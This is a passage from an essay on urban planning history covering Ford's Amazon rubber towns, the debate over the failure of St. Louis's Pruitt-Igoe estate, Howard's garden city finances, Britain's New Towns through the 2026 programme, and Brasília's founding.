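But their knowledge was mostly a reason not to start. Neither they nor the specialists who came later knew how to run a profitable plantation on the Tapajós. Growers in Latin America now plant rubber mainly in what researchers call escape areas, where the weather is dry while the trees grow new leaves, which holds the fungus back. Choosing these safer sites took formal research as well as local experience. *Assembly and Analysis of Differential Transcriptome Responses of Hevea brasiliensis* (2015) puts the continent's share of world production at only 3 per cent. In 2023 researchers in Colombia were still testing resistant varieties, as *Performance- and Resistance-Related Early Responses of Colombian Elite Rubber Tree Genotypes* describes.

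### Belterra and the end of the project

In the mid-1930s Ford's company started again at Belterra, on a plateau downriver, having learned something from Fordlândia. *Belterra and the Demise of Henry Ford's Brazilian Rubber 'Empire'*, a blog history, reports that planters mixed hardwoods with the rubber trees and used local varieties for breeding. The company also paid more attention to living conditions. But it again built a golf course, a swimming pool and a cinema, and it still hoped to run a profitable plantation in the tree's native region. The blog says the new methods avoided the leaf disease but needed a lot of expensive labour, while the NZ Herald says blight ravaged the trees. Either way, Belterra produced little rubber.

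By the end of the Second World War, manufacturers could also make synthetic rubber from petroleum. In November 1945 the company closed its operation, telling the workers only on the day the Americans boarded their ship. It had spent more than $20 million on the two towns, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. It sold them to the Brazilian government for roughly what it owed the workers in severance pay.

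Fordlândia supports both sides of the argument about markets. As DeLong would expect, a rival with a better site did better, and losses eventually made Ford's company stop, whereas a government can keep a failing village going by force. But the company took 17 years to stop because profits from cars in Michigan could cover its losses in Brazil, which suggests that a rich enough founder can ignore prices for a long time.

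Belterra remained inhabited after the plantation closed. When the NZ Herald visited, about 20,000 people lived there, most of them in farming families, and one resident said that only old people still tapped the rubber trees.

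## The view that money and policy, not design, decide the outcome: Pruitt-Igoe

Some historians think Pruitt-Igoe, a public housing estate in St. Louis, Missouri, would have failed whatever its design, because the St. Louis Housing Authority relied on rents to maintain it and the city was losing people.

The authority completed the estate in 1954 on the site of a slum north of the city centre. It had 33 blocks of eleven storeys and about 2,740 flats, though published counts differ slightly. In 1972, eighteen years later, the authority began blowing up the blocks. Photographs of one collapsing made Pruitt-Igoe perhaps the most famous failure in the history of housing.

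The architect, Minoru Yamasaki, and his partners used two fashionable ideas that critics later blamed, one for the lifts and one for the galleries. The lifts stopped only at every third floor (4, 7 and 10, according to Keel in *Pruitt-Igoe and the End of Modernity*), and people who lived between these floors walked the rest of the way. Each floor with a lift stop had a long glazed gallery, with laundry and storage rooms opening off it, where the architects hoped neighbours would get to know each other.

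Bristol (1991), in *The Pruitt-Igoe Myth*, quotes a 1965 magazine report on how the buildings turned out. Tenants called the galleries "gauntlets". Children who couldn't get home in time urinated in the lifts. Thieves had emptied the storage rooms so often that nobody used them. Three children had fallen out of windows before the housing authority fitted grilles.

### The case against the building

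In 1977 the critic Charles Jencks declared that modern architecture had died with Pruitt-Igoe. He thought the architects had followed modernist planning closely, offering sun, space and greenery in place of ordinary streets, gardens and half-private yards. The galleries meant to replace streets kept out cars but not criminals. Bristol points out that Jencks wrongly said the blocks had fourteen storeys and that the estate had won an architectural prize. These mistakes don't much affect the argument about the galleries, which Oscar Newman had already made in more detail.

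Newman was an architect who taught in St. Louis while the estate was falling apart. In *Creating Defensible Space* (1996), he recalls that residents kept their own flats in good order and that landings shared by two families were clean, but that corridors shared by 20 families and lobbies shared by 150 were filthy and dangerous.

He concluded that people look after and police an area they regard as theirs, and that each family feels less right to an area as more families share it. Two households on a landing can agree on how to behave there, and they will notice a stranger. In a lobby used by 150 households, residents can't tell whether a man hanging about is a robber or a neighbour's cousin, and they don't like to ask. A private landlord can pay a doorman to ask, but a public authority usually can't afford one.

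Newman used the term "defensible space" for areas that residents can watch and control themselves, and he wanted architects to keep other shared space to a minimum. Jane Jacobs had made a similar point about city streets, but Newman also collected crime figures. Architectural Record's *Public Housing Myths* quotes him calling the tower "the real and final villain".

Newman first compared Pruitt-Igoe with Carr Square Village, an estate of terraced houses across the street. By his account, Carr Square had an identical population but stayed full and free of trouble while Pruitt-Igoe went to ruin. The two estates also had the same landlord and were in the same shrinking city, which makes it harder to argue that design was irrelevant. But Newman gave no figures on the tenants. Carr Square was also smaller and had opened more than a decade earlier, so it may have had more settled families who wanted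 to stay.

He had much better evidence from two estates in Brooklyn, Brownsville Houses and Van Dyke Houses, which also faced each other across a street. In *Architectural Design for Crime Prevention*, Newman (1973) compared their buildings, tenants and crime records. The crime figures below are totals for 1968, with the rate per 1,000 residents in brackets.

| | Brownsville (built 1947) | Van Dyke (built 1955) |
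|---|---|---|
| Residents | 5,390 | 6,420 |
| Residents per acre | 287 | 288 |
| Main buildings | Three to six storeys | Fourteen storeys |
| Families sharing an entrance | 9 to 18 | 112 to 136 in the towers |
| On welfare | 29.7% | 28.8% |
| Robberies | 24 (4.5) | 92 (14.3) |
| All recorded incidents | 790 (147) | 1,189 (185) |
| Lift breakdowns per month | 110 | 280 |

Van Dyke had about a quarter more incidents of all kinds per head than Brownsville, but more than three times as many robberies. This fits Newman's theory well, because a robber needs a place where nobody is watching. Van Dyke had enclosed fire stairs, with heavy doors that kept sound from reaching the corridors. At Brownsville the stairs were open, and mothers left their front doors ajar while their children played on the landings. The two estates were equally dense, so architects could evidently house as many people per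 acre without towers.

Newman warned that this comparison of one pair of estates was not final proof. He also found that police were more pessimistic about Van Dyke and responded to complaints there less vigorously. Some of the gap may therefore have come from worse policing, though the layout had made the police's job harder.

Newman's wider figures give design a smaller role. Across 87 New York estates in 1967, the rate of serious indoor crime had a correlation of 0.51 with the share of residents on welfare and 0.36 with building height. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one factor can account for by itself, so welfare accounts for about 26 per cent and height about 13 per cent. For all serious crime, indoors and out, the shares are 29 and 5 per cent. Newman accepted that poverty mattered more. He concentrated on buildings because a housing authority could change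 an entrance but could do little about its tenants' incomes. Aggregate's *Defensible Space and the Open Society* describes him telling the sociologist Erving Goffman that the need was too urgent to wait for more psychological proof.

### Bristol's answer

Bristol doesn't deny that the galleries became dangerous. She argues that the architects had little say over the estate and that poverty, racism and the authority's finances did far more to destroy it.

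Officials chose the site, the number of flats and the density before Yamasaki started work. His first scheme mixed towers with lower buildings, but it cost more per flat than federal rules allowed, and a federal official insisted on 33 identical blocks. The journalist Roger Cohn reports that the density more than tripled between the early plans and the finished estate. Yamasaki wrote that low buildings were "unquestionably more satisfactory" to live in and that he defended towers only because city land was expensive.

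Federal officials then demanded more savings. The authority cut play areas, landscaping and ground-floor toilets. The locks and doorknobs it bought broke on first use, and the wind blew panes out of the flimsy window frames.

This is a better defence of the architects than of the building. If an official removes the ground-floor toilets and children then use the lifts as toilets, the design is still at fault. Bristol shows that money and politics shaped what the authority built, but Newman could still be right that the result was dangerous.

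She is more convincing about the years after Pruitt-Igoe opened. The authority had planned Pruitt for Black tenants and Igoe for white ones. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregation in 1954, white families soon left or took their names off the waiting list, so the estate became almost entirely Black, in a poor Black district.

Pruitt-Igoe was also built to relieve a housing shortage that was about to end. Heathcott reports in *Public Housing Stands Alone* that in April 1945 only 108 of the 22,000 homes for Black tenants in St. Louis were vacant. (The chapter disputes the belief in its title.) Planners expected the city to keep growing, but it lost 27 per cent of its population between 1950 and 1970. Federal mortgage insurance helped white families buy new houses in the suburbs, and Black families who could afford it moved into the homes those families left. The city couldn't expand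 to take in the suburbs, because its boundary had been fixed since 1876, and it got no share of their taxes.

Occupancy at Pruitt-Igoe peaked at 91 per cent in 1957 and then fell. Newman later wrote that it had never passed 60 per cent, which would mean people had avoided the place from the start. Bristol's figure of 91 per cent is more precise and fits better with her evidence that the first tenants were pleased with their flats.

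### How empty flats starve the occupied ones

Under the Housing Act of 1949, a local authority had to pay for running and repairing its estates mostly from rents. This worked while the flats were full. But a half-empty block needs nearly as much heating, lighting and lift maintenance as a full one, so almost all the lost rent has to be cut from spending on repairs.

Suppose an estate has 1,000 flats that each rent for $50 a month. Running the estate costs $35,000 a month however many flats are occupied, and keeping it in good repair costs another $10,000. With 900 flats occupied, the rents come to $45,000 and cover both. Then 50 families leave for the suburbs and nobody replaces them. Suppose also that for every $100 a month missing from the repair budget, two more families get fed up and leave by the following year.

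| Year | Flats occupied | Monthly rent | Left for repairs | Families who then leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | $42,500 | $7,500 | 50 |
| 2 | 800 | $40,000 | $5,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 700 | $35,000 | Nothing | 200 |
| 4 | 500 | $25,000 | $10,000 short of running costs | – |

By year 2 the estate has lost one family in nine but half of its money for repairs.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out other problems St. Louis had. The remaining tenants were getting poorer, so the authority could not make up the loss by raising rents. Federal grants arrived from 1965 but did not stop the decline. In the late 1960s the authority moved people out of the emptiest blocks to save money, and crime rose sharply because the deserted buildings suited drug sellers.

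The first 50 families may have left because they found a cheap house elsewhere, as Bristol and Heathcott think, or because they were afraid of the lifts, as Newman would expect. The calculation gives the same decline in either case. But where there is a long waiting list, as in New York, new tenants replace those who leave and the decline never starts.

### What the tenants said

A woman who moved into Pruitt-Igoe in 1957 thought of it as an oasis in a desert, but ten years later another tenant called it hell on earth.

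The sociologist Lee Rainwater ran a large study at Pruitt-Igoe in the mid-1960s, in which researchers spent time with the families. In *Behind Ghetto Walls* (1970) he argued that the violence and vandalism were an understandable response to poverty and racial discrimination. He thought better housing would do little good unless people's incomes also rose. But he also thought that surroundings could do harm, and in a passage that Newman quotes, he wrote that rubbish, bad plumbing and rats made people feel like moral outcasts. Most of these are failures of upkeep and would be just as demoralising in a terraced house.

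Welfare rules made family life harder. HUD (2014), the federal housing department, reports the views of Chad Freidrichs, who made a documentary about the estate. The state supported only families without a man in the home, so a father with no work could help his children most by moving out. Freidrichs also said that the housing authority was slow to respond to tenants and that the surrounding area gradually lost its transport, jobs and food shops.

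In 1969 tenants at Pruitt-Igoe and two other St. Louis estates stopped paying rent for nine months. The strike was one of the few ways they could put pressure on the housing authority, but because rents paid for repairs, it also used up much of the authority's remaining money.

The writer Tom Wolfe later claimed that residents had held a meeting and called for the buildings to be blown up. Bristol says Wolfe made this up. In fact, a local group that included former residents offered to buy and renovate four of the blocks, and the federal government rejected the offer.

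### Too many children for too few adults

In *Modernist Architecture Failed Public Housing*, another chapter named after the belief it disputes, Hunt points to the ratio of young people to adults rather than to money or galleries. In 1968 Pruitt-Igoe had 2.63 people under 21 for every adult, while New York's federally subsidised estates had 1.04. That means about 275 adults per 1,000 residents at Pruitt-Igoe and 490 in New York. Even careful parents would struggle to keep order with so few adults, and lifts break easily when children play in them.

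Hunt's main evidence comes from Chicago, where the Robert Taylor Homes opened with some 20,000 young people and 7,000 adults. Most lived in two-parent working families, and the Chicago authority still had money. Within a year, tenants were complaining that teenagers had taken over the stairs and laundry rooms and were throwing bottles from the galleries. If the trouble began before the money ran out, a lack of money can't have caused it.

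The Chicago authority had brought this about by deciding to house large families, and four-fifths of the flats at Robert Taylor had three or more bedrooms. This was both a policy and a design decision, since it shaped the layout of the flats. Hunt doesn't claim that the proportion of minors explains everything, and it can't explain the gap between Brownsville and Van Dyke, since minors made up about 57 per cent of residents in both.

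### Towers that lasted

Van Dyke is also the best evidence against Newman, because it survived. In 1970 its tenants were breaking hundreds of windows a month and complaining about the heating. Bloom visited in 2013 and reports in *High-Rise Public Housing Is Unmanageable* that about 4,000 people still lived there. Despite the title, Bloom argues that high-rise public housing can be managed. New York had more than 2,600 public housing blocks in 2014, over half of them seven storeys or higher, with less than 1 per cent of flats vacant.

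Bloom gives much of the credit to staff. In 1952 New York's housing authority had one employee for every twenty families, and a caretaker swept the stairs and mopped the lifts of each tall block every day. The authority also installed faster lifts, so that children had less time to damage them while waiting. New York had the money for this and St. Louis didn't. Metropolitics' *Social housing in New York* adds that the authority chose its tenants and turned away many of the most vulnerable applicants. New York's record is therefore partly due to tenant selection, and other cities could copy it only by leaving the poorest families to find homes elsewhere.

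Low buildings have not reliably prevented decline. In the early 1970s architects built Marcus Garvey Village, 625 flats in the same part of Brooklyn as Van Dyke, on Newman's principles. Nettler (2013), in *On the Limits of Social Change Through Design*, cites a report that its early promise had become almost impossible to imagine. Density is also a poor explanation for Pruitt-Igoe's failure. *Pruitt-Igoe, East St Louis, Missouri, USA* (2017), a textbook case study, gives the estate's density as 500 people per hectare, against 750 at the Barbican, a sought-after estate in London.

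Singapore is the hardest case to explain for those who blame Pruitt-Igoe's failure on its high-rise design. Its Housing and Development Board, founded in 1960, houses more than three-quarters of the country's residents, nearly all of them in high-rise flats. Many of its early blocks had the long shared corridors and lifts stopping only at some floors that critics condemned in St. Louis. People misbehaved in these blocks too, and in the 1980s the authorities fitted some lifts with urine detectors. But the blocks stayed full, and from 2001 the government paid to alter many older ones so that lifts stopped at every floor.

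Singapore differed from St. Louis in nearly every other way. Most Singaporean households buy their flats on 99-year leases, so they lose money if the block decays. Residents include teachers and shopkeepers as well as the poor, and they pay monthly charges for upkeep. The city was growing and short of land, and the government enforced its rules strictly. Singapore's example shows that towers with long corridors can work for decades, but not which of these advantages made them work. Its planners also came to favour shorter corridors shared by fewer families, as Newman would have advised.

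### What neither side explains

Critics who blame the design struggle to explain Singapore, Van Dyke's survival, Pruitt-Igoe's own first years and other estates in St. Louis. Heathcott cites the political scientist Eugene Meehan, who found that twelve-storey blocks at Cochran Gardens were better occupied than eight-storey blocks at Vaughan. In police reports from the 1960s, violent crime at Pruitt-Igoe was no higher than in many low-rise districts nearby.

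Bristol's view does not easily explain why Brownsville and Van Dyke, which had the same landlord and similar tenants, had very different numbers of robberies. Heathcott says the galleries worked as the architects intended for at least ten years, but this is hard to reconcile with the description of them as "gauntlets" in 1965, or with a local newspaper already linking the design to the estate's problems in 1960.

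Some facts fit neither account. Meehan found that the upper floors of tall blocks in St. Louis were better occupied than the lower ones, although upper-floor tenants depended most on the lifts. Former tenants of public housing remember large differences between buildings on the same estate that had the same plans and budget. Hunt suggests that neighbours in some buildings were better at keeping order together, but nobody measured this at the time.

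The most likely explanation is that Pruitt-Igoe's design made it fragile and a lack of money then caused it to fail. A tall block with many children and unwatched corridors needs caretakers, quick repairs and a steady supply of tenants, and St. Louis could not provide any of these for long. Terraced houses would have survived neglect better, as Carr Square did. But if the authority had built them and still lost its tenants, it would still have lacked the money to repair them.

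The authority finished clearing the site in 1976. Two schools now occupy part of it, but much of the rest became overgrown. In *Icons of Ruin*, Pines (2016) describes 33 acres of brush and trees around an electrical substation that was still in use. In 2025 a federal intelligence agency opened a large campus across the road.

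## The view that planning works within limits: garden cities and British New Towns

A moderate school of planning holds that planners should settle what households can't arrange for themselves, mainly land, transport, public services and the money to pay for them, and leave most of daily life to the residents. Its model was a scheme that Ebenezer Howard, a shorthand writer in London, published in 1898 and reissued with small changes as *Garden Cities of To-morrow* (1902). Howard proposed to run an entire town on its rents, which he expected to grow as people arrived. The St. Louis Housing Authority later had to maintain Pruitt-Igoe out of rents too, but its rental income fell as tenants left.

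In Howard's town the council would insist on proper drains and loosely control the line of the street, but otherwise encourage people to build as they liked. Some groups of houses might share a kitchen, an arrangement Soviet reformers later wanted for everyone. A private company could supply water or light if it offered better terms than the council. Howard called his description of the circular town "merely suggestive". He compared cities to magnets and people to needles, and reasoned that a new town would fill up only if it attracted people more strongly than London did. He therefore had to offer things they already wanted, such as better wages, lower rents, gardens and open country close by.

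### How rising land values would pay for a town

Land becomes more valuable when people move onto it. Howard noted that some land in London commanded a rent of £30,000 an acre, while £4 was extremely high for farmland, and he put almost all of the difference down to the presence of a large population. Normally the landowner keeps the gain. Howard wanted the town to own its land before anyone moved there, so that the gain would go to the residents. His scheme had five steps:

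1. Four trustees borrow £240,000 and buy 6,000 acres of farmland at £40 an acre.
2. They pay the lenders 4 per cent interest, or £9,600 a year.
3. They let plots to households, firms and farmers, who pay a single charge in place of both ground rent and local taxes.
4. They use this income to pay the interest and to build up a fund for repaying the loan. An elected council spends the rest on roads, schools and parks.
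5. Once the trustees have repaid the loan, after about 30 years, the council can spend that money too, for example on old-age pensions.

About 30,000 people would live in the town, on 1,000 acres in the middle of the estate, and another 2,000 on the surrounding farmland. Howard's yearly budget for the finished town was as follows.

| Income | | Spending | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 house plots at £6 | £33,000 | Interest on the land | £9,600 |
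| Business sites, at £2 for each of 10,625 workers | £21,250 | Fund to repay the loan | £4,400 |
| Farms | £9,750 | Public services | £50,000 |
| Total | £64,000 | Total | £64,000 |

The income comes to £2 a head, less than half the £4 10s. that Howard thought the average person in England and Wales paid in ground rent and local taxes. Interest alone comes to 6s. a head. As an example of the saving, the town's 24 acres of school sites would have cost £228,000 at the prices London's school board had paid, nearly as much as the whole estate.

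Howard's arithmetic mostly holds up. Thirty payments of £4,400 total only £132,000, but if the fund earns 4 per cent it reaches about £247,000, enough to repay the loan. The scheme is weakest in the years before the town fills up. Howard planned to build one ward, a sixth of the town, at a time. With one ward full and the farms still paying their old rent of £6,500, the trustees would take in about £15,500. Interest and the repayment fund would use up £14,000, leaving £1,500 to provide roads and schools for 5,000 people and pay the interest on anything the town had borrowed to build them.

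Howard was less liberal about shops. He thought duplicate shops wasted money and pushed up prices, so the council would let only one draper, for example, trade in each ward. If enough residents disliked the draper's prices, goods or treatment of staff, they could petition the council to let in a rival. The Illinois judges who made the Pullman company give up its houses had objected to a single landlord having this sort of power, but Howard welcomed it because a landlord could do more than an ordinary council. He thought these powers would be safe with a council that the tenants elected.

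### What Letchworth and Welwyn kept

In 1903 Howard's supporters formed a company and bought about 3,800 acres at Letchworth, in Hertfordshire. They kept Howard's single landowner, belt of farmland and separate factory district. They also capped dividends at 5 per cent a year, so that any further profit would go to the town. They dropped the circular plan and the glass shopping arcade, which mattered little, but they also replaced the elected landlord with company directors.

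The company also made a major change to the rents. Few people wanted to build on land if the rent might keep rising, so the company let plots at fixed rents on long leases, typically 99 years. As a result, much of the increase in the plots' value would go to the leaseholders rather than the town for most of a century.

Money was short in the early years, as we would expect from the one-ward sum, and the company paid no dividend until 1913. By 1960 the estate was valuable enough for outside investors to seize control of the company. In 1962, about sixty years after Letchworth was founded, the town needed an Act of Parliament to bring the land into public ownership. A charitable foundation now owns the estate and spends the income locally, which is fairly close to Howard's scheme.

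Howard began a second town, Welwyn Garden City, in 1920. The town's company ran the main shop, and some residents resented having so little choice. The company gave up its limit on dividends in the 1930s, and the government took over the town's development in 1948. Elsewhere the name spread faster than the financial scheme. A modern introduction to a book by Ewart Culpin, a central figure in the garden city movement, describes how the movement turned to planning towns in general "on garden city lines". In practice this often meant trees, gardens and low density, without common ownership of the land.

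### The New Towns Act of 1946

After the Second World War, the Labour government adopted the garden city as a way of moving people out of crowded and bombed cities, with the state replacing Howard's trustees. Under the New Towns Act, a minister chose the site and appointed a development corporation to build the town. The corporation could buy land by agreement or compulsion. It borrowed from the Treasury over 60 years, which largely solved Howard's problem with the early years, since the Treasury could wait for repayment.

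Local people had very little say. The government chose Stevenage, a small Hertfordshire town, as the first New Town. When the minister, Lewis Silkin, spoke there in May 1946, the crowd heckled him and somebody let down his car's tyres. He told them it was no good jeering, because the town was going to be built. Opponents put up signs renaming the railway station "Silkingrad". They also took him to court, arguing that he had made up his mind before the public inquiry. The House of Lords ruled against them in 1947, holding that the minister had to consider objections genuinely but did not have to be impartial like a judge. The people who later moved to Stevenage elected an ordinary local council, but they had no vote on who ran the corporation.

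From 1947 to 1959 the corporations paid landowners roughly what their land was worth in its existing use, so most of the gain in land value went to the public. After 1959 owners again received the market price, including "hope value", the extra that a buyer will pay for a field because it might one day get planning permission. They still could not claim any increase caused by the new town itself.

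Howard had meant the gain in land value to stay in the town. The development corporations spent heavily on their towns while they existed, but when the government wound them up, a national body took over most of their remaining land, shops and offices and sold them for the Treasury's benefit. Local councils generally got the rented houses and the cost of repairing them. Milton Keynes did better than most. In a small-scale version of Howard's scheme, its corporation handed its parks to a trust in 1992, along with commercial property whose income helps pay for the parks' upkeep.

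### From Stevenage to Milton Keynes

Stevenage's planners divided a town meant for 60,000 people into neighbourhoods of about 10,000, each with its own primary schools, shops and community centre, and hoped that people of different classes would mix there. They put the factories in a separate district. This plan is close to the nesting of groups that Christopher Alexander criticised, and the Middlesbrough survey he cited gives good reason to doubt that residents would keep to their own neighbourhoods.

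The government designated Milton Keynes, in Buckinghamshire, a New Town in 1967. Its planners assumed that they could not predict how 250,000 people would want to live. They laid out main roads in a loose grid, about a kilometre apart, and let the squares between them develop in different ways. They wanted shops and schools near the edges of the squares, so that families could use those in neighbouring squares and not have to depend on their own.

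But a family needed a car to make full use of this freedom, because homes and destinations were so spread out that frequent buses were hard to run. A plan meant to leave people's choices open therefore pushed them towards driving. Most people seem not to have minded much. In *Milton Keynes: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1986), Jeff Bishop found that residents liked the place more than many professional critics did. They thought of it as a collection of villages among trees, although its planners had intended a city.

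### Did people get the "new town blues"?

The most famous evidence against moving people out of old cities comes from *Family and Kinship in East London* (1957). The sociologists Michael Young and Peter Willmott interviewed families in Bethnal Green, a poor district of London, and others who had moved from there to a council estate in Essex. In Bethnal Green, many married women saw their mothers every day. After the move, wives' meetings with close relatives fell from about 17 a week to about three. Neighbours kept to themselves, and families spent more time at home watching television. Many still thought the move was worth it for the house and garden.

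The estate was Debden. London's county council had built it mainly as housing, with far less local industry than a New Town, so it is only indirect evidence about towns such as Stevenage. Young and Willmott may also have made the old district sound too close-knit. The historian Jon Lawrence later reread their surviving interview notes and found more friction between relatives, and more people who wanted to leave, than the book suggests. But New Towns also separated young couples from their parents, and some corporations later set aside homes for tenants' parents.

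Newspapers were by then writing about "new town blues", a loneliness they found particularly among young mothers. In *Mental Health and Environment* (1964), Stephen Taylor and Sidney Chave tested the idea by comparing Harlow, a New Town north-east of London, with a London council estate outside the city and an old London borough. In each place, about a third of adults complained of problems such as nerves, depression, irritability or poor sleep. If New Towns made people unhappy, these complaints should have been more common in Harlow than in the old borough. Adults with such problems were more likely to dislike where they lived, so the phrase may have arisen because unhappy people in New Towns blamed the town.

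Taylor was a member of Harlow's development corporation, so he was not neutral, and some of the unhappiest residents may have left before the survey. Even so, the result counts against both enthusiasts and critics. Harlow had jobs, clinics and parks close to people's homes, and it seems to have had about as many anxious and sleepless residents as other places.

### Location, selection and subsidy

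The programme did well if judged by growth. According to the New Towns Taskforce's *Report to Government* (2025), the 32 post-war towns now house about 2.8 million people. Milton Keynes has just under 300,000 people, produced £13.3 billion of output in 2022, and has one of the country's highest rates of business start-ups. The Taskforce also cites the success of Peterborough, Northampton and Warrington, but these were sizeable towns long before the 1960s, and some of their growth would have happened anyway.

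Skelmersdale, in Lancashire, had the same kind of corporation as Milton Keynes, with the same legal powers. The government designated it in 1961, mainly to rehouse people from the Liverpool area, and planned for 80,000 residents. Two of its biggest employers closed their factories there in the 1970s. Today it has about 40,000 residents and no railway station, and several of its neighbourhoods are among the most deprived tenth in England, according to official figures. Milton Keynes is on a motorway and a main railway line between London and Birmingham, and has a thriving economy, which Skelmersdale never had. Even so, some estates in Milton Keynes are also in the most deprived tenth.

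The towns around London also had a favourable mix of residents. A family normally needed a job in the town to get a house, and the new factories mostly hired young, skilled workers, so few pensioners, labourers or unemployed people could move there. This kept unemployment down and would have improved almost any health statistic. Tenants who later changed jobs could keep their houses, so employers did not have the hold over residents that Pullman's managers had.

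Government help mattered too. The state lent money for 60 years, subsidised housing and used building permits to discourage manufacturers from expanding in London. For a time, homes and jobs matched unusually well. In *London's New Towns* (1969), Ray Thomas found that people in the New Towns were more likely to work locally than people in other towns around the capital. This difference shrank as more households bought cars and commuted further.

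Location probably had the most influence on which New Towns prospered. Planning had more effect on what residents got for their money, including the roads, houses and open space that Forsyth and Peiser judged better than those of ordinary estates. The corporations could not have provided as much if they had paid building-land prices for farmland. But in 2002 a House of Commons committee warned that much of what they had built was wearing out at the same time. The corporations were gone by then, and most towns had lost the commercial rents that, in Howard's scheme, would have paid for repairs.

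### The British programme in late 2026

In September 2025 the Taskforce recommended 12 sites for a new generation of towns in England. Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office, narrowed these to seven in the housing ministry's *New Towns Draft Programme* (MHCLG, 2026). Each would have at least 10,000 homes. *Large-Scale New Communities* (Pennycook, 2026), the housing minister's statement to Parliament, presented the programme as a successor to the 1946 Act. The programme gave priority to Tempsford in Bedfordshire, two adjoining sites in Enfield on the edge of London, and the South Bank in central Leeds. The government aimed to start building at least three towns before the next election.

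The programme takes most of its methods from the New Towns Act of 1946. The Taskforce prefers development corporations to any other way of building the towns. The corporations would first try to buy land by agreement, and could then use compulsory purchase. MHCLG wants to use the rise in land value to fund affordable housing and public services.

The money this yields depends partly on hope value, the extra that buyers pay for land because it might get planning permission. Suppose an acre is worth £10,000 as farmland and £500,000 with permission for 15 houses. A buyer who sees a one-in-five chance of permission might pay £108,000. If the corporation has to match that price, the extra £98,000 adds about £6,500 to the cost of each home. *Back to the Future*, a report on the new programme, explains that a 2023 Act again allows public buyers to leave hope value out of the price.

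The old argument about who decides has also returned. The LGA, which represents local councils, supports removing hope value but does not want centrally directed bodies to sideline councils. The TCPA, a planning charity descended from the association that Howard founded in 1899, backs modernised corporations that involve the public. Unlike in Stevenage, the ministry has promised to keep consulting residents, but consultation does not give them a vote on the corporation's board.

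Several of the seven sites are not new towns in Howard's sense. The Leeds and Manchester schemes would fit more homes into existing cities, and Milton Keynes would get about 40,000 more. The Enfield scheme would build up to 21,000 homes, partly on London's Green Belt, the protected open land around the capital. Howard wanted permanent farmland around a town, but under the draft policy the importance of new towns would probably justify building on Green Belt land.

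MHCLG chose among more than 100 possible sites mainly by their size, their likely effect on economic growth and how easily they could be built, with some attention to spreading them around England. It did not compare them on quality of place, because most plans were at too early a stage. Skelmersdale's experience suggests that it is sensible to consider economic growth first, since good design there could not make up for a weak local economy. The Taskforce seems to agree, as it doubts that new towns are the best remedy for places with little prospect of growth. The draft sets a target for each town of 40 per cent affordable housing, at least half of it for social rent, but the ministry accepts that some sites will find this harder to meet than others.

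MHCLG had promised a final list of sites for summer 2026. In mid-October, Enfield Dispatch's *Reassurances sought from government over viability of 'new towns' programme* (2026) reported that people in Enfield were still waiting for a decision. The same day, the House of Lords Built Environment Committee's *Lords Committee warns of delivery risks* (2026) listed shortages of building materials, workers and utility connections among the obstacles. The committee also thought suppliers and builders would not expand until they were sure the government would go ahead. Ministers said they remained committed. In late November Curtis and Notes on Local Government (2026), in *The New Towns programme is on life support*, still called the plan uncertain and blamed a slow civil service and hostile councils.

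Delay is a particular problem for a scheme that relies on cheap land. Howard's trustees were to buy the whole estate before the prospect of a town raised its price. The present government inherited a published list of sites, and the Taskforce had warned that naming them might push up land values before anyone bought the land.

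## Whether a city's form can change how its people live: Brasília

The planners of Brasília wanted to use its buildings and roads to change how Brazilians lived, whereas Ebenezer Howard expected his garden city to attract people by offering things they already wanted. James Scott uses Brasília as a leading example of high modernism. Its planners followed the Athens Charter more completely than perhaps anyone else, and they built on a plateau with fewer than one inhabitant per square kilometre, so if a city's form can change a society, there should be signs of it in Brasília.

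Brazil's constitution of 1891 set aside land for an inland capital, but governments did little more than survey the site and lay a foundation stone, because a new president usually dropped whatever his predecessor had left unfinished. Juscelino Kubitschek promised to build the capital in his 1955 election campaign, set a deadline within his own term, and met it on 21 April 1960. The architect Lúcio Costa had drawn the plan in 1957, and Oscar Niemeyer designed the main buildings.

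James Holston did fieldwork in the city in the early 1980s. Holston (1989), in *Premises and Paradoxes*, the first chapter of *The Modernist City*, identifies two premises behind the project:

1. A new city can create a society in the image of its plan.
2. That city can then serve as a model and pull the rest of the nation after it.

Kubitschek also had an economic version of the second premise. He thought a capital in the interior would bring trade to regions of subsistence farming, and that building it would speed up work on roads, power stations and steel. This could succeed even if everyone in Brasília lived as they had in Rio de Janeiro, whereas the social version required residents to adopt a new way of life before the city could spread it.

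### The same blocks for every rank

Costa placed most of the homes in superblocks along two wings, each about six kilometres long. Apartment blocks of similar height stood on columns in a shared garden, so people could walk underneath them. Every four superblocks were to form a neighbourhood unit with its own schools, church, clinic, cinema, shops and club.

The state corporation that built the city described its social goals in its magazine as if they had already been achieved. The blocks were meant to prevent "the hateful differentiation of social classes" by all having the same façades, heights and facilities. Senior officials and junior clerks would live side by side, large families would get large flats whatever the father's rank, and the children would grow up as friends.

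The state also decided who lived where. Holston (2011) explains in *Generative copies* that until 1965 people generally got their flats through their employer, so Bank of Brazil staff had one superblock and Air Force Ministry staff another. A clerk could live near a director because the state assigned him a flat there, not because of the architecture, though the architecture did make their homes look alike from outside.

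Costa was less egalitarian than the corporation. His 1957 report allowed for differences in social standing by making some superblocks more desirable than others, though he hoped grouping them in fours would still mix people somewhat. He also asked the corporation to provide decent, cheap housing within the plan for the whole population.

The boldest change was to do away with the ordinary street. Costa put homes, offices and entertainment in separate sectors joined by fast roads, with no rows of buildings along the pavement and hardly any corners where people might run into each other. In *Spaces of Insurgent Citizenship*, Holston argues that without street crowds, people find nothing to do outdoors and spend their time in homes, cars, clubs and shopping centres. Club owners can choose who comes in, which nobody can do on a street corner, so he thinks a plan meant to mix the classes gives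 them more ways to avoid each other.

This is plausible, although richer Brazilians also live behind gates in São Paulo, which has plenty of streets. Removing the street probably made it easier to avoid other classes, but it can't have created the wish to avoid them.

### The builders stay

The government reserved the planned core, the Plano Piloto (Pilot Plan), mainly for civil servants. The labourers building it had no place there, and the government expected most of them to go home when they finished. Many stayed, sent for their families and put up shacks on land they did not own.

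In *The Modernist City*, Holston describes how these squatters organised and demanded somewhere permanent to live. In June 1958 the government gave in and founded Taguatinga, a satellite town well outside the core. Costa had not wanted satellite towns until the core was full, but this first one opened nearly two years before the capital's inauguration. The government had also meant to demolish the Free City, a settlement of wooden buildings, in 1960. Its traders and residents fought a long campaign to save it, and Congress made it permanent in 1961.

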